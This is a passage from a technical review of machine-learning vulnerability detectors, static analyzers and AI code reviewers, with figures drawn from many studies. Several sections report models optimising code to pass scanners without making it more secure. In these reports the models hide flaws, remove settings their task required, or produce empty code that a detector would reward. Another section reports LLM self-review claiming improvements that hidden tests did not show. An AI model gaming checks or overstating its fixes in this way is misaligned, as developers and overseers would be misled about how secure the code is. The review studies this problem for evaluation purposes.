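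Duplicates may also explain some of the gains from over-sampling, because repeated functions are easier to memorise. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of test functions in BigVul were copies of training functions. At that rate, about 270 vulnerable functions in each of Yang and colleagues' BigVul test sets would have copies in the training data, more than enough to fill LineVul's top 100.

Some of the published numbers also need care:

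- For under-sampled LineVul on the Chromium and Debian data, the reported precision is 74% and the reported recall is 28%. These are probably swapped. If they were right, LineVul would have flagged roughly 100 functions, and about two-thirds of its top 100 would have to be vulnerable, not 49%.
- IVDetect's results on raw code seem to come from single runs. Its precision in the top 10 is always a whole number of tenths, which would be very unlikely for an average of 20 runs. One of its F1 scores, 0.46, is also higher than its precision of 0.286 and recall of 0.492 allow.

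### Why LineVul collapsed

LineVul can learn from BigVul without re-sampling. Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (*An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection*, 2022) trained it with its original settings and measured 96% precision and 88% recall, averaged over three seeds. Zhang and Chen (*VulValidate*, 2026) obtained a ROC AUC of 0.965 and a recall of 81% with LineVul. Their Devign model had a ROC AUC of 0.695, almost the same as in Yang and colleagues' study, so the data probably do not explain why LineVul did so much better than in that study.

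Class imbalance alone therefore cannot have caused the collapse. Yang and colleagues suggest that their scores are lower than published ones because they averaged 20 runs while others reported their best, but Steenhoek and colleagues' scores are also averages. Another possible cause is the learning rate, which Yang and colleagues set to 0.00005 instead of LineVul's original 0.00002. Fine-tuning with too high a rate can leave a model that always predicts the same class. If that happened, balancing the data made training less sensitive to a poor learning rate, and lowering the rate might have worked better. Even the best re-sampled LineVul scored 0.825, far below the 0.965 that Zhang and Chen got without re-sampling.

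These results do not show that the successful versions of LineVul could detect vulnerabilities in general. In *From Lab to Reality* (2025), LineVul had an F1 of 91% on BigVul, but on three other datasets its F1 was only 13% (ICVul), 2% (FFmpeg and QEMU) and zero (Juliet).

### Did the detectors look at the vulnerable lines?

Yang and colleagues also asked whether re-sampling taught detectors to recognise the flaws themselves. For the vulnerable BigVul functions that a detector had flagged, they used explanation tools to find the parts of the code that most influenced the prediction. They counted a "hit" when at least one of the top-ranked parts lay in the vulnerable lines.

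For LineVul, over-sampling raised the hit rate from 39% to 41% for the most influential token, and from 66% to 82% for the top ten. Repeating the vulnerable functions until they outnumbered the secure ones two to one raised the hit rate for the most influential token to 47%. For ReVeal, over-sampling raised the hit rate for the most influential connection in the code graph from 55% to 67%. Yang and colleagues conclude that over-sampling helps detectors learn real vulnerability patterns, although at least a third of the correct flags were still not based on the vulnerable lines.

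The LineVul comparison is weak because the model trained on the original data found only about four vulnerable functions per test set, while the over-sampled model found several hundred. The two hit rates therefore describe very different groups of functions. All six kinds of re-sampling raised ReVeal's hit rate to between 65% and 69%, but five of them lowered its ROC AUC, so a higher hit rate evidently does not mean a better detector. Most of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels are also wrong, so many hits may be on lines that a developer edited for some other reason.

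Yang and colleagues offer a second argument, about why under-sampling raises recall. They drew a two-dimensional map of ReVeal's vectors and counted the secure functions close to each vulnerable one. On BigVul the average fell from 41.4 to 2.6 after under-sampling, which they interpret as the removal of confusing neighbours. But under-sampling kept only one in 16 secure functions, and 41.4 divided by 16 is 2.6. The other datasets show the same pattern:

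| Data | Secure neighbours before | After | Expected from random deletion alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 41.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Chromium and Debian | 38.1 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| FFmpeg and QEMU | 6.7 | 5.4 | 5.5 |

Under-sampling removed some of the secure functions but did not separate the classes any better. The proof that re-sampling only moves the threshold applies in this case.

### When moving the threshold left nothing flagged

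If re-sampling only moves the threshold, moving it directly should work just as well. Guo and colleagues tried this with CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on their nine datasets. They tested every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on validation data, then applied the best one to the test data. In 9 of the 18 model-dataset pairs, the detector no longer found any vulnerable functions.

They blame distribution shift, a difference between the validation and test data. But they split each dataset at random and kept the class ratio the same, so the two sets could differ only by chance. Chance matters for LibPNG, whose test set had eight vulnerable functions, but it cannot explain the result on the larger of their two FFmpeg datasets, where both models had zero recall on a test set with about 750 vulnerable functions.

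The choice of "best" threshold is a more likely cause. Guo and colleagues do not say which measure they used to choose it, but it cannot have been F1. Just over half of the functions in that FFmpeg dataset are vulnerable, so a threshold of zero, which flags every function, gives an F1 of about 0.68. The best threshold for F1 must do at least as well on the validation data, and random splitting would not reduce the F1 to zero on the test data.

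The results look more like those of a search for the threshold with the highest precision. Wherever the models still found vulnerable functions at the new threshold, precision rose or stayed at 100%. On CodeXGLUE, both models had 100% precision and about 5% recall. A very high threshold can give 100% precision on validation data because the few functions that score above it happen to be vulnerable, and then flag nothing in the test data.

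Recall did not rise in any of the 18 cases. The argument for moving the threshold is that detectors trained on imbalanced data need a lower one, so this experiment did not really test that argument. Musayev chose thresholds by F1 and also split the data at random, but got very different results. Tuning the threshold lowered F1 by 0.009 on average when there were fewer than five negatives for every positive, and raised it at every higher level of imbalance.

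### An experiment that would settle the dispute

A better experiment would be to train the same detector on the original data, on over-sampled data and on under-sampled data, then compare the three versions at the same false-positive rate. Researchers would set each version's threshold on validation data, for example to flag 0.5% of secure functions, and measure recall on a test set that keeps the original class mix. If all three versions had the same recall at several false-positive rates, re-sampling would only have moved the threshold. If a re-sampled version found more flaws, re-sampling would have improved how the detector ranks vulnerable functions against secure ones at the false-positive rates users need.

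Ding and colleagues found with PrimeVul that the benefit of class weights disappeared at a fixed false-positive rate, but they did not test re-sampling. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), removing samples from one class clearly changed a deep network's predictions, although weighting the loss did not correct for class imbalance. *VulDec* (2026) suggests that the results may also depend on the model. On data with 3% vulnerable functions, smaller models had the best F1 when trained with class weights on four secure functions for every vulnerable one, while larger language models did best with equal numbers of each. Both schemes give the classes equal total weight, so theory alone would not predict a difference.

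When training the detector on the original data, researchers should try several learning rates and keep the checkpoint that ranks validation examples best, not the one with the highest accuracy. Otherwise they may again compare re-sampling with a failed training run.

Tests of re-sampling also need several random seeds. When Steenhoek and colleagues trained nine detectors with three seeds each on the FFmpeg and QEMU data, the predictions for an average of 35% of the test functions changed between runs. F1 varied much less, with an average standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points, but that is as large as many of the gains studies attribute to re-sampling.

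Finally, the test data need reliable labels and no copies of training functions. Zhang and Chen used AI agents to run the code behind BigVul's "vulnerable" labels and rejected 43% of them. On the corrected test data, LineVul's precision fell from 91% to 47% and its ROC AUC only from 0.965 to 0.960, although its scores had not changed. The test set must also be large, because even on PrimeVul, at a recall of about 10%, a difference of less than about 3 percentage points between two versions of a detector could easily be due to chance.

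## How often AI-written code is insecure, and what a scanner's flag tells

The arguments about re-sampling and false-alarm limits depend on vulnerable code being rare. AI systems now write much of the code that detectors examine, and in most security tests of such code, insecure programs are common or in the majority. If that is also true in everyday use, the class imbalance is mild or reversed, and a precision that would be excellent if flaws were rare may be worthless.

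### Three benchmarks with independent security checks

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*. They had three language models write Python programs, ran the static analyzers Semgrep and Bandit on them, and compared the flags with an oracle, a separate reference for whether a program is insecure. Many studies of AI-written code use an analyzer as the oracle, so they can't measure how often the analyzer is wrong.

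The three benchmarks have different oracles:

- SecEvalPlus has 140 programming tasks aimed at common types of weakness. A program counts as insecure if it fails a security test.
- BaxBench has 84 tasks that ask for the server side of a web application. A program counts as insecure if at least one real attack on the running server succeeds.
- RiskyPy has 73 tasks, chosen because Semgrep or Bandit had flagged a model's solution to them. GPT-5.1 judges whether each program contains an exploitable flaw.

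The table covers only programs that worked. It leaves out Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on BaxBench, where the model produced only 12 working programs. The last column can be calculated from the other figures.

| Benchmark and model | Working programs | Insecure | Precision | Recall | Secure programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 102 | 87.3% | 83.3% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-72B | 280 | 81.1% | 80.0% | 5.3% | 5.7% |
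| SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 347 | 62.0% | 75.0% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| BaxBench, Qwen2.5-72B | 67 | 61.2% | 68.0% | 41.5% | 30.8% |
| BaxBench, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 166 | 41.0% | 38.6% | 32.4% | 35.7% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53 | 56.6% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 69.6% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen2.5-72B | 181 | 58.0% | 61.2% | 81.0% | 71.1% |
| RiskyPy, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 211 | 45.5% | 47.6% | 93.8% | 86.1% |

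Between 41% and 87% of the working programs were insecure, compared with 2.7% of the functions in PrimeVul's test set. In the first row, 13 of the 102 programs were secure, which makes secure programs the rare class.

DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of the three models, had the lowest share of insecure programs on every benchmark. But stronger models also write a lot of insecure code when the task makes vulnerabilities likely. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks that involve changing an existing Python project. With GPT-5.4, the agent OpenCode met the benchmark's functional standard on 93% of the tasks and its security standard on 28%, so at least 69% of its working solutions were insecure.

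### How 83% precision can mean nothing

On SecEvalPlus, 89 of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's 102 working programs were insecure. The analyzers flagged six programs, five of them insecure, for a precision of 83.3%. That would be outstanding for a detector of rare flaws, but here six programs picked at random would include 5.2 insecure ones on average, so the analyzers did no better than chance. They also missed the other 84 insecure programs.

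BaxBench has a more balanced mix and many more flags. These are the counts for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, reconstructed from the published percentages:

| | An attack succeeded | No attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 22 | 35 |
| Not flagged | 46 | 63 |

Of the 57 programs the analyzers flagged, 22 were insecure, a precision of 38.6%, while 41.0% of all the programs were insecure. The analyzers flagged 32.4% of the insecure programs and 35.7% of the secure ones. This small difference is probably due to chance, especially since the 166 programs come from three attempts at the same 84 tasks. But there is no sign that flagged programs were more likely to be attacked successfully.

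By the precision formula from the first section, precision is higher than prevalence only if recall (R) is higher than the false-positive rate (F), meaning that the detector flags a larger share of insecure code than of secure code. Otherwise a flag is no evidence of a flaw, even if precision is high, because random flags are also mostly correct when most code is insecure.

Lift corrects for this, but it cannot rise far above 1 when flaws are common. At a prevalence of 87.3%, even a detector with perfect precision has a lift of only 1.15. Comparing R with F directly avoids this problem.

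F1 is even less helpful. On RiskyPy, the analyzers had F1 scores of 0.69 and 0.70 on the two Qwen models' programs, but flagging every program would have given 0.72 and 0.73.

High prevalence also makes the absence of a flag weaker evidence that code is secure. The danger here is trusting a clean report, rather than the false alarms that concerned Axelsson. The example detector from the first section has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. If one function in 500 is vulnerable, only about 0.04% of unflagged functions are vulnerable. At a prevalence of 87.3%, 99% of the flags are correct, but 59% of the unflagged programs are insecure.

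### Rules that miss flaws or flag harmless code

On SecEvalPlus, the analyzers found at most 5.6% of the insecure programs. Semgrep and Bandit look for patterns in code, and many of the weaknesses in this benchmark, such as a missing check, have no recognisable pattern.

CodeQL, which also traces how data moves through a program, has gaps too. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) tested seven older AI tools on 81 prompts that tend to produce insecure Python. CodeQL found no instances of six of the twelve target weaknesses, although 45 of the prompts targeted them. It had no suitable query for three of those six weaknesses. Some of the code may have been secure, but the zero counts for those three are not evidence of that, because CodeQL didn't check for them.

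On BaxBench, most of the flags on DeepSeek's applications probably came from a single Semgrep rule. The rule flags servers that accept connections from any network address, which is often unwise. But BaxBench requires this setting because the tests can't reach the server without it. Semgrep flagged about 86 of DeepSeek's 252 applications, including those that didn't work. When Lunghi and colleagues later ran Semgrep during generation, this rule came up in 78 applications.

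The BaxBench result is therefore mainly a test of one badly suited rule. Lunghi and colleagues used a standard set of 225 Semgrep rules without adapting it. A team familiar with its own deployment would turn this rule off, which would remove most of the false alarms but probably also most of the flags.

### How far experts agree on what is insecure

RiskyPy's results depend on a language model's judgement, so Lunghi and colleagues checked it against two software engineers with seven and eight years of experience. The engineers independently labelled 50 programs as secure or insecure. They agreed on only 33, or 66%.

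Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. One engineer called 30 programs secure and the other 17, so two people labelling at random at these rates would agree 46.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieved:

kappa = (0.66 − 0.468) / (1 − 0.468) = 0.36

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two expert engineers disagreed on 17 of the 50 programs, and the same engineer was stricter in 15 of those cases. One labeled 40% of the programs insecure and the other labeled 66%, so the measured prevalence of insecure code depends on who labels the programs.

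GPT-5.1 agreed with the two engineers on 74% and 72% of the programs, at least as often as the engineers agreed with each other. Where the engineers agreed, it gave the same label 85% of the time. It is a reasonable substitute for an expert, but its labels are noisy, and random errors in the labels make any real connection between flags and flaws look weaker. On RiskyPy, the analyzers flagged insecure programs 8 to 10 percentage points more often than secure ones, and the true difference may be larger. This problem doesn't affect the other two benchmarks, which rely on tests and attacks.

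### Semgrep and CodeQL against manual labels

Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, got more favourable results for analyzers. They used 1,080 Python programs, ten for each of 108 tasks. GPT-4o wrote each program, then criticised and revised it. One reviewer checked every program only for the type of weakness its task was meant to provoke, and a second reviewer independently checked 108 of them. Agreement between the reviewers was high (kappa = 0.94), probably because it is easier to agree on whether a program contains one named weakness than on whether it is secure in general.

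The reviewers found the target weakness in 39% of the programs. Semgrep flagged a similar share, 40%, but many of those were programs in which the reviewers had not found the weakness. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Analyzer | Precision | Recall | Secure programs flagged | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 52% | 54% | 32% | 1.3 |
| CodeQL | 67% | 34% | 11% | 1.7 |
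| Both flag the program | 76% | 30% | 6% | 1.9 |

These flags are some evidence that a program is vulnerable. CodeQL flagged vulnerable programs about three times as often as secure ones, and counting only programs that both analyzers flagged raised the ratio to about five. However, CodeQL missed two-thirds of the vulnerable programs, and Semgrep missed almost half.

Firouzi and Ghafari also report that Semgrep classified 65% of the programs correctly and CodeQL 61%. The precision and recall in the table imply accuracies of roughly 63% for Semgrep and 68% for CodeQL, which would make CodeQL more accurate. Labelling every program secure would be correct for 61% of them.

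The reviewers looked only for the target weakness, so a program they labelled secure may contain a different flaw. If an analyzer found that flaw, its warning could count as a false alarm, and the measured precision would be too low. This may partly explain why the numbers differ from those of Lunghi and colleagues, who counted a flag as correct if the program was insecure for any reason. The type of task also matters, because each of GPT-4o's tasks targets a well-known weakness, and analyzers have rules for many of these.

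### Writing code to satisfy the scanner

Developers can also give an analyzer's alerts to the model so that it writes better code. Lunghi and colleagues tested several ways of doing this, of which four matter most here:

- Steering runs Semgrep after every line. When an alert appears, it deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert to the model's instructions, and lets the model continue.
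- Comment also runs Semgrep after every line, but it puts the warning into the code as a comment.
- FDSP lets the model finish the program, then has it propose repairs until Bandit finds nothing.
- A variant of FDSP uses Semgrep instead of Bandit.

The table shows the percentage-point change in results on RiskyPy relative to the same model without guidance. "Clean" means the program works and neither analyzer flags it. "Secure" means the program works and the oracle classifies it as secure.

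| Method | Qwen 14B: clean | Secure | DeepSeek: clean | Secure | Qwen 72B: clean | Secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +21.9 | −2.7 | +47.0 | +11.9 | +25.1 | −4.1 |
| Comment | +24.7 | 0.0 | +12.3 | −6.8 | +28.8 | +0.5 |
| FDSP with Bandit | +27.4 | −4.1 | +43.8 | +13.7 | +27.9 | −4.1 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | +28.8 | −4.1 | +48.4 | +9.1 | +29.7 | −4.6 |

The share of clean programs rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share of secure programs rose significantly in only two, both with DeepSeek. The share of secure programs fell in seven, so small samples can't fully explain why so few comparisons showed a significant gain.

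False alarms account for much of the gap. The analyzers flagged 189 of the working programs that DeepSeek wrote for RiskyPy without guidance, and 99 of those were already secure. Removing a harmless pattern from such a program lets it pass the analyzers without making it more secure.

Some programs also stopped being flagged but stayed insecure. This happened in 8.6% to 12.1% of the cases in which a Semgrep rule interrupted Steering on RiskyPy. Lunghi and colleagues warn that optimising against an analyzer can hide flaws instead of fixing them. Their count doesn't prove that the model hid flaws, because it includes programs in which the model fixed the flagged problem but a different flaw remained.

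Other programs became safer but stopped working. FDSP raised the share of Qwen2.5-72B's programs that the oracle judged secure from 42% to 70%, but lowered the share that worked from 83% to 52%.

Even the gains with DeepSeek may have little to do with the analyzers. When DeepSeek criticised and revised its own programs without any alerts, the share that both worked and were secure rose by 11.0 points, almost as much as with Steering. However, self-criticism generated 18.3 times the usual amount of text, compared with 1.7 times for Steering.

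On BaxBench, following the alerts broke some applications. Although the models were told to ignore any alert that conflicted with the task, they removed the required network setting in 79 of 83 cases. With Steering, successful attacks on DeepSeek's applications fell from 32% to 22%, but working applications also fell, from 66% to 48%. Attackers can't break into a server they can't reach, so a security score is misleading unless the program also has to work.

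Le and colleagues compared four sources of feedback, including an analyzer and their own system, FALCON, which attacks the running program and checks what happens. GPT-5.4-mini wrote programs and revised them over five rounds, using one source of feedback at a time. The researchers measured the improvement with functional and security tests that were not used in the feedback.

| Source of feedback | Improvement according to the feedback | Improvement on hidden tests |
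|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| Language model reading the code | +16.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Security tests written by a language model | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

CodeQL's feedback led to a real but small improvement, which CodeQL's results did not overstate. The percentages fit a set of 119 tasks, so 6.7 points would be eight programs. The language model that read the code reported three times as much improvement as CodeQL did, but none of it showed up in the hidden tests. So any imperfect detector, not just a static analyzer, can become less reliable once a model revises its code to pass the detector's checks, and a team needs a separate test to notice.

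### Flaws in ordinary repositories

All these benchmarks use tasks for which a model can easily write insecure code. The share of insecure programs on them is therefore a poor estimate of the share in everyday programming, where many changes have nothing to do with security.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) searched the code added in 8,933 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, for text patterns linked to eight types of weakness. The pull requests came from popular GitHub repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the pull requests by AI agents and 4.6% of those by people. Among the agents, the rate ranged from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code, whose pull requests were also much larger.

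A text pattern can't show that code is exploitable, misses flaws that depend on context, and can match harmless code. An early version of one pattern matched ordinary import statements, which inflated the count for that weakness about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected the pattern.

A different definition of a security problem gives a very different rate. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) studied 4,022 agent pull requests from AIDev, the collection Kraishan also used. Using a language model as judge along with manual analysis, they found a security problem in 38.9%. But 82.3% of the problems concerned the software supply chain (the outside components a project depends on), which none of Kraishan's eight patterns covers. The two studies may also have sampled different files. Neither figure is the share of pull requests with an exploitable flaw.

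The largest study, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), ran Semgrep on the code before and after 302,579 commits by AI tools. It found that 5,142 commits, or 1.7%, introduced at least one security warning. In a manual check of 99 warnings, 86% were valid. However, this sample covered every kind of code-quality warning, and only 4.7% of the warnings in the study were about security. The sample therefore probably contained about five security warnings, far too few to show how accurate they are. One rule about file paths produced 38% of all the security warnings.

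*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) reports that 98.5% of AI pull requests that nobody commented on caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities. That figure could include pull requests that fixed one vulnerability and added another.

Comparisons between AI and human code also disagree. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected coding-agent sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. When agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code, Semgrep reported about 3.8 times as many security warnings per line as in code people wrote themselves. Kraishan found fewer warnings in AI code. The developers in SWE-chat were early adopters and chose which work to give the agents, so the type of work may explain part of the difference. Both studies also count warnings rather than confirmed flaws.

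The most carefully checked figures are for whole applications. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) sampled 200 publicly accessible web applications that were at least 90% AI-written. AI agents searched the code for flaws and tried harmless attacks on the live sites. Two of the researchers then reviewed each remaining candidate and counted it only if both considered it exploitable. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 182 applications (91%) had at least one. About two-thirds of the vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity.

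The applications had 0.41 confirmed vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines of code. At that density, a 60-line change would contain about 0.025 vulnerabilities on average, so at most 2.5% of such changes would contain at least one. An application can therefore easily have several flaws even if nearly all the AI-written changes that built it were harmless.

That calculation is only an illustration. Deng and colleagues counted the flaws that remained in finished applications, not the flaws in each change, and people had built those applications quickly, writing little of the code themselves. Developers of established projects may review AI-written code more carefully. Deng and colleagues also had no comparison group of human-written applications, so their results don't show whether AI made these applications less secure.

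Nobody has yet taken a random sample of AI-written changes from ordinary projects and had experts confirm which ones are exploitable, so we don't know how common vulnerabilities are in such changes. This matters when choosing a detector because precision depends heavily on prevalence. With the error rates that Firouzi and Ghafari measured, Semgrep's precision is 52% and CodeQL's is 67% when 39% of programs are vulnerable. If only 2% of changes were vulnerable and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 3% for Semgrep and about 6% for CodeQL.

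## Whether reviewers of AI-written code should favour precision or recall

Many teams now have an AI reviewer read each pull request and comment on the problems it finds. Choosing how readily it should comment means trading missed flaws against false alarms. OpenAI's developers chose precision for their reviewer, while many people who work with security tools say they prefer recall.

### OpenAI's case for precision

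OpenAI trained its coding agent, Codex, to review code as well as write it. The reviewer, described in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025), checks every pull request inside the company, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms because developers bypass slow or noisy tools.

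Google had a similar experience with FindBugs, a static analyzer for Java. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes three failed attempts to make it part of developers' routine. In the third, FindBugs posted its warnings as comments on proposed changes. Google dropped this system in 2011, partly because false alarms had made developers lose confidence in the tool. Google later required that fewer than 10% of warnings shown during code review be "effective false positives", meaning warnings that developers see but do nothing about.

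### When a comment is worth raising

Trębacz and colleagues weigh the expected benefit of a comment against its expected cost. Let q be the probability that the comment is correct, S the loss it would avoid, V the cost of checking it and F the harm done by a false alarm, such as lost trust. The expected value of raising the comment is:

qS − V − (1 − q)F

The developer pays V whether or not the comment is correct. The value is positive when:

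q > (V + F) / (S + F)

This is Elkan's cost threshold again, with V + F as the cost of a false alarm and S − V as the cost of a missed flaw. The table shows the break-even probability when V and F are both 5.

| Loss avoided (S) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | never worth raising |
| 20 | 40% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% |

In the first row, the problem is too minor to justify the effort of checking the comment, so even a comment that is certainly correct wastes time. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a personal research notebook.

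The break-even probability applies to each comment separately, and average precision will usually be much higher. Suppose a reviewer has 30 possible comments: ten with a 90% chance of being correct, ten with 50% and ten with 15%. If S is 100, all 30 are worth raising, and about 52% of them will be correct. If S is 20, only the first 20 are worth raising, and 70% of them will be correct. A team with a break-even of 10% should therefore not aim for an average precision of 10%. Average precision can also be good even when a few comments have almost no chance of being correct and should be dropped.

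The formula is only as good as its input values, and Trębacz and colleagues call their own balance "an opinionated guess". Developers can change it through written instructions for a project or part of one, so a payment system and a research notebook can have different thresholds.

### The case for recall

A serious security flaw can make S very large. If attackers copy a hospital's patient records, for example, no later fix will make the records private again. In such cases, reviewers who follow the formula will report weak suspicions.

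Many practitioners seem to agree. For *False negative* (2023), Ami, Moran and colleagues interviewed 20 people who had worked with static analyzers for security. Nearly all preferred to miss fewer flaws, even if that meant many more false alarms. An engineer who worked on car sensors described a flaw that cost millions after managers decided not to run the analyzers on a minor fix.

Researchers often recommend that at most 20% of warnings should be false, but some interviewees accepted 80% or more. A healthcare developer would accept five false alarms to avoid one missed flaw, so a comment with a 17% chance of being correct would be worth raising. With V and F at 5, such a comment breaks even if missing the flaw would cause a loss of 55. That is only 11 times the cost of checking a comment, so the developer's preference is not extreme for security flaws.

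*Static Analysis Deployment Pitfalls* (2022) argues that a tool can save time overall even if most of its warnings are false, because rejecting a false alarm is quick and a correct warning saves the developer most of the work of finding the defect. But it acknowledges that developers resist false alarms out of proportion to the time they take.

The interviewees' tolerance for false alarms also had limits. One would have checked 100 false alarms to find real problems, but had abandoned a tool that found none. Another had told an employer that a tool with 80% false alarms was a waste of time. Interview answers may also not match what people do at work. One interviewee said that false alarms waste time but do no real harm, and later described bypassing an analyzer's checks to get the security team's approval. Ami and colleagues recruited many of the 20 interviewees through their own professional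 contacts, so the group may not be typical.

### Over-sensitive checks during training

Trębacz and colleagues themselves favour recall for the automated checks that score a model's output when OpenAI trains it to write code. No developer has to read the alarms, so V is close to zero. The checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer of real code often has to guess what the developer intended.

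False alarms still do harm in training, because the model learns to write whatever passes the check. Random false alarms should mostly cancel out over many samples, but consistent ones teach the model to avoid harmless code. One consistent false alarm came from the Semgrep rule that led models to remove a required network setting in Lunghi and colleagues' experiments.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that a generator trained too hard against a check may become overly cautious or adopt a style that scores well on the check, so they train the reviewer for developers as a separate task. They do not report an experiment on this risk. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) takes precautions against it when training a code generator against a vulnerability detector. An empty program has no vulnerabilities, so the detector alone would always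 reward it. The method therefore also rewards the generator for keeping the length and structure of its code close to what it wrote before this training, and penalises code that is secure but unusable.

These precautions should stop the crudest tricks. But as with code revised to satisfy a scanner, the model could still learn to write flaws that the detector does not recognise. High recall at the start of training therefore does not guarantee high recall at the end.

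### How developers respond to false alarms

The case for precision depends on how much false alarms lead developers to ignore correct comments. If a reviewer finds 60% of flaws and developers act on 90% of its correct comments, they fix 54% of the flaws. A more sensitive version might find 80%, but if developers act on only half of its correct comments, they fix 40%. The sensitive version gets more flaws fixed only if developers act on more than 67.5% of its correct comments.

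Research on other kinds of alarms is mixed on whether false alarms make people respond less to warnings. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers of safety alarms usually set thresholds very low to avoid missing anything, so most alarms are false. People then trust the alarms less and respond more slowly and less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. But *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving-simulator studies in which people followed warnings about equally often at different false-alarm rates. In the paper's own second experiment, drivers ignored the warnings whether they were reliable or not. Developers have much more time than drivers to check whether a warning is correct.

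*Quieting the Static* (2023) cites estimates that between 18% and 86% of static analyzers' warnings are false, depending on the tool, and reports that many organisations avoid these tools because of misleading warnings. But false alarms are only one reason developers don't act on warnings. During one week in 2009, hundreds of Google engineers reviewed 3,954 FindBugs warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of them but fixed only 16%, because many of the real bugs were not important enough to fix.

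*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) studied 3,109 pull requests in projects that use AI agents. Developers merged 45% of those that only AI had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. The paper attributes this gap to noisy AI comments. However, maintainers probably spend their time on pull requests they want to merge, and the ones they neglect may get only an AI review. None of these studies varied only a code reviewer's false-alarm rate, so they cannot show how much recall a team should give up to keep developers' attention.

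Developers may instead trust a precise reviewer too much. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that people are more likely to stop monitoring a system properly when it is highly reliable. In code review, the most dangerous form of this is what *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* calls reliance, which means taking the absence of an alarm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A reviewer that comments only when it is confident will be silent more often, including about more code that has flaws.

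Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, and the practitioners in Ami and colleagues' study expected human reviewers to catch whatever the tools missed, but there may be no human reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of AI-written pull requests in popular repositories, and AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. Some maintainers may have read the code without commenting. But where nobody reads it, any flaw the AI reviewer misses enters the project, which makes each correct comment more valuable and justifies a lower threshold for commenting.

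### Code changes as a sign of correct comments

OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of these comments lead to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. The 46% and 53% figures would measure precision only if every change followed from a correct comment and every ignored comment was a false alarm.

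Authors can change code in response to a wrong comment, perhaps because that is quicker than checking whether the comment is right. At OpenAI, they often make the change with the help of Codex. A comment from one copy of the model could then lead another copy to change the code without anyone examining the problem closely.

Developers also reject correct comments. About once a week, someone at Google marked one warning about a text-formatting function as "Not useful" and reported it as wrong. The warning was right every time, and the reports stopped when the warning's developers explained the problem more clearly. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's reviewer, Trębacz (2025) recalled initially dismissing comments that an hour of investigation showed to be correct. Checking a comment can therefore take far more effort than the 5 assumed in the earlier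 example. If V were 60, the break-even for a loss of 100 would rise from 10% to 62%.

Larger studies of open-source projects confirm that when developers don't act on a reviewer's comment, this is weak evidence that the comment was a false alarm. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code edits suggested by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those suggested by people. They also examined 383 AI suggestions that had received a reply but had not been adopted. Only 28.7% of these were incorrect, and for another 24.0% the developer had fixed the problem differently. If these were typical of all unadopted suggestions, about 24% of all AI suggestions would be incorrect, compared with the 83% that developers did not adopt.

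*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examines comments that developers answered but never marked as resolved. Of the 470 comments sampled, developers accepted 114 and rejected 67 as incorrect. Another 112 concerned deliberate design decisions. Across the whole dataset, developers were most likely to act on comments that included a ready-made code change, and less likely to act on long or complex ones. The share of comments that developers act on therefore depends on presentation as well as correctness.

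Asking developers to mark wrong comments can undercount them, because developers can ignore a wrong comment without marking it. InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers at Anthropic marked fewer than 1% of the findings from the company's own AI reviewer as incorrect, but the share that was actually incorrect may be higher.

### Codex reviewing its own code

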